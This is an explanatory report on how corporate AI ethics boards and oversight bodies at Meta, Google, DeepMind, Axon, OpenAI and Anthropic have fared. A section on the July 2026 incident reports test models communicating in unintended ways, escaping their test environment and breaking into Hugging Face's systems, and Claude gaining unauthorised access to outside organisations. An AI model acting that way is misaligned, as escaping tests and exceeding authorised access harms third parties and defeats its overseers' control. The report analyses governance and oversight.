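Critics argue that companies create ethics boards mainly to improve their image and delay regulation. Douek concludes that the Oversight Board's fundamental purpose was to make Meta's decisions seem legitimate. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, first suggested something like a supreme court for the company in April 2018, a little over a week before he faced hostile questions in Congress. Douek compares the board to courts under authoritarian governments, which may be fairly independent but cannot decide the issues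 that matter most to the rulers.

Some evidence suggests that voluntary measures can reduce the demand for law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. All three groups became less keen on strict regulation when they learned that companies had joined a fairly modest voluntary programme. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* reaches a related conclusion with an economic model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

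The experiments measured what people wanted, not which laws passed, and pollution is a more familiar problem than AI. The Oversight Board began work in 2020, but the European Union still regulated Meta through the Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022. However, Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect when every company in an industry took part. So although a shared ethics board for AI companies could build up more expertise than a board serving one company, it might also do more to persuade lawmakers that they needn't act.

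Supporters reply that a board set up for bad reasons can still do good, because its members get access that other critics don't have. Douek accepts much of this. She says the Oversight Board has won reforms that campaigners had sought for years and has revealed a good deal about how Meta moderates content.

The best example is probably "cross-check", a programme that gave posts by high-profile users extra review before Meta removed them. Harmful posts could stay up for weeks while they awaited this review. The Oversight Board made 32 non-binding recommendations. Meta then cut the time taken to resolve 90% of these reviews by 96% between late 2022 and early 2023, according to figures it gave the board. Meta employees told Lawfare that some reforms the board prompted had met resistance inside the company. But a whistleblower, not the board, first exposed the problems with cross-check, and the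 board later complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming with it about the programme.

The Oversight Board says Meta has carried out 75% of its more than 300 recommendations. This is a respectable record for advice, though Douek objects that counting recommendations doesn't show whether users are better off. Companies may also accept easy recommendations and reject burdensome ones. The board admits that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like".

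Public criticism makes it harder for a company to ignore a board, but only if the company minds the criticism. In April 2025 the Oversight Board rebuked Meta for "hastily" ending its American fact-checking programme. Zuckerberg had already defended the change as a move away from censorship, and many people saw it as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration. Meta kept the new policy. The board's co-chairs went public again in October 2026 with a statement prompted by Meta's handling of the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest movement (Oversight Board, 2026).

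## What happened when ethics boards disagreed with the company?

Meta still funds its Oversight Board after years of public disagreement with it. Four bodies with less power fared worse. Google cancelled its outside AI council nine days after announcing it. DeepMind's health unit lost its review panel when Google took over the unit. At Axon, the American company that makes Tasers and police body cameras, nine of the twelve members of an ethics board resigned. OpenAI's well-being council still existed in June 2026, but the company had continued with plans for an erotic chatbot after every member reportedly objected.

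### Google's 2019 council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to advise on hard questions under the company's AI principles, such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. The members were to meet four times that year, and Google would publish a summary of their discussions. They had no power over products, and four meetings would give them little time to learn what a company of Google's size was doing.

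Google chose all eight members of the board, who included computer scientists, a philosopher and William Burns, a former American deputy secretary of state. Many employees objected to Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because she opposed legal protections for transgender people. Some also disliked that Google chose Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, less than a year after promising to leave Project Maven.

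On 1 April, employees published a petition asking Google to remove James, and more than 2,000 of them signed it. They argued that AI systems already tend to work badly for the groups she had campaigned against, and that appointing her endorsed her views. The argument for including James was that the council needed a range of political opinion, including that of the many Google users who agree with the Heritage Foundation. She later wrote that she had wanted to help make AI more responsible but had met hostility.

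One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, had withdrawn before the petition appeared. On 4 April Google dissolved the council. The council had drawn criticism for a few controversial choices, according to Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI*.

Employees had asked Google to remove one council member, but it dismissed all seven who remained. Since the council never met, nobody knows whether Google would have taken its advice. The episode is better evidence of how much power Google's staff had in the spring after the walkout, and of how easily a company can ruin a board by choosing its members alone and in private. Google said it would find other ways to get outside opinions, but seven years later DeepMind's staff were still asking for an independent ethics body.

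### DeepMind Health's review panel

When DeepMind launched a health unit in February 2016, it also announced a panel of outsiders to scrutinise the unit's work with Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The unit's main product was Streams, an app that warned hospital staff when a patient's blood tests suggested sudden kidney damage.

The panel had nine members, including its chair, the former member of parliament Julian Huppert, and Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, wrote that he had wanted people who would "yell at us". Privacy experts pointed out to Quartz that none of the members specialised in data protection, although the panel hired a lawyer who knew the subject.

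The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel had unusually generous terms. According to its first annual report (2017), members signed no confidentiality agreement, set their own agenda and could talk to the press at any time. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on staff and outside experts without the company's approval. In return, they had to publish one report a year. The panel commissioned security tests of the Streams app and the data centre, and a study of how the app fitted into hospital work. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, the head of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies to copy the arrangement.

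The most important question in the panel's first report concerned a deal made before the panel existed. DeepMind started working with the Royal Free, a London hospital group, in 2015, and the Royal Free passed it 1.6 million patients' records. New Scientist exposed the scale of the deal in 2016. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, found that the original arrangement had broken that law. The panel's report came out two days later, according to Digital Health's *DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*. So a magazine and a regulator had already established the most serious failing in DeepMind's work with the NHS. The panel added an argument for holding DeepMind Health to a higher standard than other companies handling medical data. Huppert wrote that this was right because Google already reached so far into people's lives.

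The second report, from June 2018, looked more closely at the company's plans. The reviewers wanted DeepMind Health to be more open about how it would make money, according to Digital Health's *Deepmind Health should be 'more transparent about business model'* (2018). Lovett reported in *Independent review of DeepMind raises questions over company's business model, monopoly threat* that they also raised questions about the company's relationship with Alphabet and its potential to become a monopoly. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) set out 12 principles that went beyond the law. Among other things, they required the company not to seek excessive profits from the public sector and to make its systems work with other companies' products. DeepMind Health agreed to have the panel judge it against all 12 every year.

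DeepMind's panel never reached an open disagreement with the company. *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced in November 2018 that the Streams team would join Google. DeepMind said the panel was too focused on Britain and "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*. This reason is not very convincing, because the company could have added members from other countries. Google discussed restructuring the panel but was disbanding it by April 2019. Engadget, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that members had by then questioned their access to information, the force of their recommendations and whether DeepMind could stay independent of Google.

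There is no public evidence that Google closed the panel because of its criticism, and the reorganisation alone may explain the closure. The timing was still bad for patients. A DeepMind spokeswoman had said in 2017 that the company would never link patient data to Google products or services. Outsiders had much more reason to check that promise once Google ran Streams, but the panel with the right to check it no longer existed. DeepMind said the hospitals would keep control of their data.

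Unlike DeepMind's own panel, which the company could close, the Information Commissioner's Office was outside its control. The regulator expected the measures set out in its audits to remain in place after the transfer. Google retired Streams in 2021.

### Axon's AI Ethics Board

Axon set up its AI Ethics Board in 2018 to advise on technology for police. The company claims that more than 95% of state and local law enforcement agencies in the United States use its products, so a change at Axon affects many people.

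The dozen members of Axon's ethics board included academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. Its chair was Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University and founder of the Policing Project, which works on how communities can govern their police. Members learned about products that Axon was only thinking about building, and they could publish reports. Axon had also promised to consult them before announcing something as contentious as an armed drone, but it didn't have to follow their advice.

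#### Face recognition

In 2019 Axon's ethics board advised against putting face recognition on police body cameras. It had concluded that the technology wasn't reliable enough to ethically justify its use, and studies had found higher error rates for some races, ages and sexes. Axon agreed to follow the advice.

This is probably the best-documented case of an AI ethics board changing a product. Civil liberties campaigners were pressing for the same thing, so the board wasn't solely responsible. But Axon made its decision a year before Amazon, Microsoft and IBM restricted police use of their face recognition during the protests of 2020, which suggests that the board's advice mattered. The decision was also easier because Axon had no such cameras on sale, so it gave up a possible future business but didn't have to take anything away from customers.

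The members later listed other results of their work in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Axon had withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media, supported legislation to control licence plate readers, and set up a separate group of community leaders to comment on its products. The members had reason to think well of their own work, though they wrote the list while condemning the company.

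#### The Taser drone

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year on a proposal for a drone that could fire a Taser. In the version it studied, police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise shoot someone, so it could save lives. In spring 2022 the board still voted 8 to 4 against even a small pilot. Because the members knew Axon might ignore the vote, they also worked out what controls a responsible pilot would need and started writing a public report.

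On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company had begun developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. Axon would install them in schools and other public places, alongside cameras that streamed live video. Axon's ethics board had never considered this use and had warned the company for years against constant live surveillance.

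Friedman told The Markup, in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, that he had "begged" Smith not to go public without the consultation that the board's operating principles required. He didn't understand the hurry, because Axon's own best estimate was that a working drone was at least a couple of years away.

Smith said he was "catastrophically disappointed" that police at Uvalde had waited for more than an hour before confronting the gunman. He argued that drones in schools would be like sprinklers, which limit the damage from a fire before firefighters arrive. He also thought the public should be discussing the idea, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Axon later estimated that police could have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57% of the fatal shootings it analysed. The company didn't share the analysis when The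 Markup asked about it, so it is hard to judge how reliable the figure is. The figure also concerns shootings by police and doesn't show how well a drone would stop a gunman in a classroom.

Nine of the twelve members resigned on 6 June. They wrote that the drone had no realistic chance of stopping mass shootings and that the surveillance would harm communities that police already watched too closely. The same day, Axon said it was pausing the project. Smith regretted that the members had left before the company had a chance to address their technical questions.

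Eight members of Axon's ethics board voted against the pilot and nine resigned, so at least one of those who left must have voted for the pilot a few weeks earlier. That member presumably objected more to the announcement, or to the way Axon made it, than to the original drone. Members can stay on an ethics board after losing an argument with the company, but staying is much harder when the company no longer waits to hear their arguments before acting.

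#### What replaced the board

In September 2022, Axon introduced an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council of academics and community leaders. Axon calls the council independent, but an Axon executive vice president leads it, and it reviews only "a limited number of products per year". A year later, The Markup found no public reports from the council on Axon's website, and the old board's reports and recommendations seemed to be gone too.

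The former members kept working on the subject and published their report on Taser drones in January 2023. They recommended that a human always make the decision to use force and that local lawmakers approve any use of the drones. They also warned that officers who see people only as figures on a screen might use force more readily. The Jubitz Family Foundation, which promotes alternatives to violence, asked Axon's shareholders to vote to end the project. Axon opposed the proposal.

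The pause was temporary. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw a longer-term opportunity in robots carrying "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian maker of drones for police and military use. That September a spokesman said the company was still exploring the idea and had nothing for sale. The resignations therefore seem to have delayed the drone and perhaps narrowed its intended use, since by then Axon was more interested in public safety agencies than in schools.

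#### Face recognition returns

On 3 December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. Up to 50 officers wore them until the end of the month, according to Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025). The software compared faces with two watch lists, one of 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and one of 724 people wanted for serious crimes. Officers on patrol received no alerts. Specially trained colleagues checked the matches later, and the city's police commission was to review the results before any further tests in 2026.

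Smith described the trial as "early-stage field research", not a product launch. He said the technology had become much more accurate during six years of laboratory work. Axon acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can make it less accurate for people with darker skin, and said a human must review every match.

The test doesn't necessarily contradict the board's advice. The members had objected that face recognition wasn't reliable enough in 2019, and a silent trial with human review is a fairly cautious way to find out whether it has improved. But outsiders can't check whether it has. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a report republished by Ada Derana as *AI-powered police body cameras get tested in Canada* (2025), that Axon should publish its evaluations. Axon declined to name the company that supplies the face recognition model. In 2019 a board of outsiders could have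 asked to see the evidence and told the public what they thought of it. By 2025 Axon employed a director of responsible AI and had a council led by one of its executives.

Alberta's privacy commissioner did have a legal role, because the province requires an assessment for projects that collect highly sensitive personal data. Her office received the assessment on 2 December, the day before the cameras went live.

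### OpenAI's well-being council

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025, after families had sued over teenagers' suicides. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the council would advise the company, ask questions and help define healthy AI use for people of all ages. It had eight members, mostly academics who study mental health or children's use of technology. By June 2026 OpenAI listed six, without explaining the change.

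OpenAI chose the council's members and promised them regular meetings. It had already consulted some of them about parental controls and, on their advice, had softened the messages that tell parents a teenager may be in distress. The company did not promise to publish the council's advice or to wait for it. It made clear that the council couldn't stop a product, writing, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

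Hours after OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. He hadn't warned his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. Altman argued that the company should treat adults like adults, which is reasonable. Written erotica is legal and popular, and a company that refuses to provide it to adults who ask has to explain why.

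In January 2026 OpenAI briefed the council on the plan, by then called "adult mode". All the members reportedly opposed it. They warned that erotic chats could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that children would find ways to access them. One member pointed to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to the chatbot and said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead.

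All of this comes from one Wall Street Journal report, published in March 2026. The Decoder and Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* repeat its account, so they don't independently confirm it. The Decoder mentions a unanimous vote, while Engadget describes unanimous warnings, and it isn't clear that the members formally voted.

#### Why OpenAI shelved adult mode

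OpenAI originally planned to launch adult mode in December 2025, then in early 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, telling Axios that it wanted to focus on higher priorities such as making ChatGPT more intelligent, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month it put the feature on hold indefinitely. It wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, AFP reported in The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

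That reason closely matches the council's first warning, which makes it tempting to credit the council. But the company had heard the warning in January and carried on for about two months. Several other things were going wrong in the meantime:

- The system that estimates users' ages classed minors as adults about 12% of the time at one point. Around 100 million minors used ChatGPT each week, so if the rate applied to all of them, it would have let in 12 million. OpenAI said its accuracy was in line with industry standards.
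- Models that engineers had trained to avoid sexual content were hard to retrain. When the training data included such content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026).
- Some investors thought the feature would earn too little to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation. Elon Musk's company xAI had just been through a scandal over sexual images made with its chatbot, Grok.
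- Some staff doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission. One senior employee left over it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.

The age-detection failures are a separate matter from the council's advice. The council predicted that determined teenagers would get around the checks, but the 12% figure measures how often the system lets in teenagers who haven't tried to trick it. OpenAI could have discovered this fault without outside advisers, and it would have been a strong reason for delay even if the council had fully supported the idea.

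The council was right about the danger to minors and eventually got what it wanted from OpenAI, but the public evidence doesn't show that it changed the company's decision. The investors may well have mattered more. The council's objections may also have given worried employees a better argument, or executives may have reconsidered after the Journal made the objections public. The hold came shortly after that report, though the latest postponement came before it.

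OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed adult mode. The company said it dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and that her opposition to the feature was unrelated, according to Thubron in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*.

In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in a Brazilian newspaper. OpenAI has not said it has permanently dropped the plan.

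### How the four bodies compare

Information, independence, power and durability make it easier to see where each body was weak.

| Body | Information | Independence | Power | Durability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's council | None, as it never met | Google chose the members | Advice | Nine days |
| DeepMind Health's panel | Broad access and its own experts | DeepMind chose the members, who controlled a small budget | Advice and publication | About three years |
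| Axon's board | Early sight of products, until Axon skipped the consultation | Outside chair | Advice and publication | About four years |
| OpenAI's council | Company briefings | OpenAI chose the members | Advice | Still in place in June 2026 |

DeepMind's panel had the best terms, but the clearest change to a product happened at Axon. One reason may be that Axon's board had a specific question to answer before the product existed, while DeepMind's panel spent much of its first year on a data deal that the hospital and the company had already made. The panel's later criticisms concerned DeepMind's business model and ties to its owner, which the health unit's managers could do little to change.

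None of the four could delay anything. Even a 60-day delay would have mattered at Axon, where Smith announced the drone nine days after Uvalde, while the country was still in shock. It would have mattered less at OpenAI, which was already behind schedule.

OpenAI's council has lasted, but that is weak evidence of its strength, because an ethics board that never obstructs the company can last a long time. The council has no published reports that the company could object to, and OpenAI could make its plans without the council's agreement.

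### Did resigning work better than advising?

At Axon, Smith made his announcement despite the vote against the pilot, but the resignations and bad publicity led to a pause within days. The resignations seem to have worked after advice had failed. Belfield describes this choice using the economist Albert Hirschman's terms "voice", which means trying to change an organisation from inside, and "exit", which means leaving it.

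Ethics advisers have less leverage than researchers when they threaten to resign. A company may be unable to finish a model if a hundred engineers leave, but every product team can keep working if nine advisers do. The company loses the reputation it gained from having the advisers, which hurts it only if customers, investors or journalists care. Police departments were buying Axon's cameras before its ethics board existed and kept buying them afterwards.

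A threat to resign also works only once. After June 2022 the former members still published, but they no longer saw Axon's plans before everyone else. Three members stayed, but Axon replaced the board within months, and no one from the old board was there to question the face recognition trial in 2025. A member deciding whether to resign therefore has to weigh delaying one product against years of influence over others, and guess how much influence the board still has. Axon's board probably had very little by June 2022.

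At Google, publicity was effective without the council's help, but it harmed the council. The employees who signed the petition had leverage because the company needed their labour. They used it to influence who would advise Google, and the company was left without the council. At OpenAI, the publicity came through the press, probably from people who thought the public should know what the council had been told and how it had answered. No member of that council is known to have resigned in protest.

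Advice seems to work best when it comes early. Belfield draws on research suggesting that groups of experts have more influence on policy when the issue is still uncertain, when they have access to decision-makers, when they get involved early and when they agree with one another. The face recognition advice fits this fairly well. The drone advice does not, because Smith had already described a Taser drone saving a daycare centre in a 2019 book, three years before the board voted. OpenAI's council was united and had a hearing, but Altman had publicly announced adult mode three months earlier, and it is much harder to persuade a chief executive to drop an idea after he has promised it in public.

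Four well-known cases can't show how often companies follow an ethics board's private advice. Suppose a board makes 40 recommendations. The company accepts 25, quietly ignores 14, and rejects one so offensively that the members resign. Newspapers will cover the resignation, and most readers will conclude that the board was useless. They won't hear about the 25 recommendations the company accepted or the 14 it ignored, so the board's true record could be better or worse than the famous case suggests.

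Companies advertise some of their successes, as OpenAI did with its parental controls, but they choose the flattering ones. A fairer count would include every recommendation a board made and how the company responded, including those it rejected. Meta has to respond publicly to its Oversight Board's policy advice, which makes at least a rough count possible. OpenAI has made no such commitment to its council, and outsiders learned about their most important known disagreement from a newspaper.

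## Do bodies with legal power over AI releases do better?

Two bodies at AI companies have the legal power that the ethics boards at Google, DeepMind, Axon and OpenAI lacked. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the release of a model, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of the company's directors. OpenAI's committee has formally asked for two models to be delayed, and it had the authority to require the delays. But the committee also existed when OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and it is still unclear what its members had heard beforehand. Even less is publicly known about the record of Anthropic's trust.

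### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI started as a non-profit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. In December 2024 it proposed a restructuring that would have left the non-profit with no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could object because they supervise charities. Delaware's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After long negotiations OpenAI kept the non-profit in control, and in October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object.

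The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, which gives it alone the right to appoint directors.

The foundation can also remove directors, but shareholders can too. By a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group of campaigners who follow the company closely, treats this as a real weakness, because investors could remove directors for caring too much about the mission. But removing a director this way looks hard. If the foundation voted a 26% stake against a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have to support it, and the foundation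 would then choose the replacement.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation's board, not the company's. Under the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025), the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get. Delaware obtained matching commitments. Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett said the deal envisions a "pretty active role" for the committee, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

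Neither side can end the California memorandum without the other's written consent, and a court in San Francisco would settle any dispute over it. No ethics board has had comparable legal backing. The foundation could still weaken the committee. It must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't expressly require the attorney general's consent. Removing the committee's power to halt releases would probably breach the memorandum, but a smaller change might not. The foundation's directors can also give up the special shares, and with them control of the company. They must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which would allow that long to prepare a challenge.

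### How a release decision works

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. Sam Altman or his delegate then makes the decision. Senior managers brief the Safety and Security Committee on safety evaluations for major releases, The Decoder reported when OpenAI set out the committee's duties in 2024. The committee can let a release go ahead, stop it, demand changes or ask for more information.

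If the advisory group recommends another month of testing and Altman decides two weeks is enough, the committee could insist on the full month, require three months, or refuse the release altogether. It can only make his decision more cautious, so it couldn't order the release of a model he had turned down.

It is less clear what happens if the committee does nothing. Under the memorandum, the committee is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the foundation and the company. If that means the company can't release a major model until the committee approves, managers have to bring it the evidence. If the committee can only object, the model goes out unless members notice a problem in time. The contract isn't public, and neither is the 2024 board document that defines the committee's authority.

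The committee's remit seems broad. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press that "we're not just talking about existential concerns here" (Fortune, 2025). The remit could cover a chatbot whose poor design harms people's mental health as well as a model that helps someone build a weapon. By that description, the committee could also have stopped the erotic chatbot that OpenAI's well-being council opposed.

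### Two formal requests for delay

The best evidence that the committee uses its power comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its non-profit origins. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that there had been no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), which quotes the transcript, called this encouraging but noted that the public doesn't know when or why the committee stepped in.

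Kolter testified under oath, and his account is more specific than any evidence OpenAI's ethics advisers have been able to give of what their work achieved. His reference to a "final review" also suggests that the committee routinely reviews some models before launch. But OpenAI was defending itself against the charge that it had abandoned its mission, so an active safety committee helped its case. The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), but the verdict wasn't a finding that the committee works well.

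It would be useful to know how long the delays were. Holding back a flagship model for two months while a rival launches its own would be an impressive use of power, whereas managers would have had little reason to resist a four-day delay to a minor update.

### The Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which reported on the company's own technical review.

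Some of those signs were weeks old. Not For Private Gain's account, based on that review and press reports, begins in May, when an OpenAI team noticed the models communicating with each other in an unintended way. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. The company learned that its models were behind the attack only after Hugging Face had announced it publicly.

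Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before the break-in. If it did, its members misjudged the danger or didn't press hard enough, and OpenAI needs better members. If it didn't, OpenAI needs a rule requiring staff to report such incidents to the committee. It seems more likely that the committee hadn't heard, though this is a guess, because the staff who handled the June incident didn't think it serious enough to stop a test.

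OpenAI (2026) assigned the committee to oversee the review of the incident. This is a normal job for a board committee, but a thorough review would have to cover what the committee itself knew, and its members have an obvious interest in what the review finds.

The committee's best-known power, halting releases, was also no help with the break-in because the models were still in testing. The memorandum lets the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models, so members could presumably have demanded a safer test environment. But that would have required them to follow the company's day-to-day research, which is much harder than reading a file before a launch. Anthropic has had a similar problem. It disclosed in July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing.

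OpenAI became more cautious afterwards. In early August it slowed work on its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Its safety framework required the slowdown, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. That run restarted on 28 August.

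In September OpenAI decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explains the decision in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have influenced these delays, but no public evidence shows that it ordered them. The delays show that OpenAI's managers will sometimes hold back a model themselves.

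### Part-time members and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain argues that the committee can't supervise a company as large and fast-moving as OpenAI with the resources it appears to have. All its members are part-time. The foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the ones it announced were to work on grants and general operations. As of September it had no chief executive and no publicly known staff for overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company "ensures safety" and described the foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

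This is a serious criticism, because four or five part-time directors can't check a long technical evaluation without help. But it is partly a criticism of the foundation, because the California memorandum requires the company to lend it whatever staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. So the foundation could ask for, say, 15 engineers to work for the committee, and the company would have little ground for refusing. Engineers on loan would still depend on the company for their careers, so the foundation would do better to hire at least some of them directly.

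The foundation may not have asked because almost the same people run both organisations. In early September 2026, every one of the foundation's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor, for example, runs a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

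The foundation also gains from growth. It holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could make the committee favour speed.

OpenAI defends the overlap by saying it avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission and commercial success moving together. Sitting on the company's board does help directors learn about its plans early, while a completely separate foundation might know little and spend its time fighting for documents. But that is a reason to give foundation directors access to company meetings, which Kolter has without a vote on the company's board, and it doesn't explain why nearly all of them should have a duty to both the foundation and the company.

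#### Paul Christiano's appointment

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He kept the government job but will recuse himself there from model evaluations and from anything involving OpenAI.

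He is very well qualified, and his arrival answers part of the criticism. In 2025 the committee consisted of Kolter and three directors who also sat on the company's board. If all of them stayed, two of the five members now serve only the foundation, but the other three are still a majority. One of those three, Adam D'Angelo, runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major OpenAI customer.

The attorneys general had given OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who served only the foundation. Christiano satisfies Delaware's version of this condition, which requires two such directors. California's version refers to "at least one current NFP director" (NFP is the non-profit), which could mean that someone already on the board in 2025 had to leave the company's board. If so, OpenAI has kept to the spirit of the promise but perhaps not its wording. Adding an expert is arguably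 better than reassigning an existing director, although it doesn't reduce the overlap between the two boards' other members.

Christiano's appointment doesn't give the committee any staff, and the committee still depends on people inside OpenAI being willing to report problems. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired, addressed an open letter to the committee, among others. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that the company's handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right, the committee will hear about fewer problems than it did before.

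### Is it harder to fire Altman now?

A committee that can stop a model is more convincing if the board can also replace a chief executive who ignores the committee. OpenAI reportedly made that harder in October 2025. Its new bylaws require two thirds of the company's non-employee directors to agree to fire the chief executive, whereas a simple majority of the non-profit's board used to be enough, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). The claim comes from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified about non-profit governance in Musk's lawsuit. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's lawyers had engaged him, which is a reason for some caution, but an expert witness would be foolish to misstate a bylaw that the other side could produce in court.

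The report's claim that Altman needed only two allies among the seven voting directors doesn't quite match the arithmetic. If Altman was the only employee among them, six directors could vote on his removal, and two thirds of six is four. With two allies he would lose by four votes to two, so he needed three. Two would be enough only if the rule counted all seven directors, including Altman, because removal would then take five votes.

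The board has since grown to eight non-employee directors. Removing the chief executive now takes six votes, so three allies can still save him, whereas he would need four under a simple majority rule.

The foundation can get around the two-thirds rule by replacing the company's directors. The foundation had 11 directors of its own after Christiano joined, assuming nobody left. If they decide by simple majority, six of them could replace Altman's allies on the company's board with people willing to fire him. Kolter and Christiano would need only four of the other nine. This would be slow and very public, so staff and investors would have time to organise, as they did in 2023. The rule therefore protects Altman more from a sudden vote than from a foundation determined to remove him.

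### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gives outsiders power over who sits on its board, but not over individual models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. In principle, those four can outvote the other three on anything the board decides by majority.

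Shareholders choose the other three. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its founders have had 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so in practice they can choose all three. Outside investors can't outvote them, even by voting together. The trust therefore matters most if the founders themselves want to do something reckless, perhaps because a rival is ahead or the share price is falling. People often describe it instead as protection against investors who want profit at the expense of safety.

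That makes it awkward that the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders' involvement could help preserve the mission, since they presumably chose people who believed in it, but it could also make it hard for the trustees to believe the founders are wrong.

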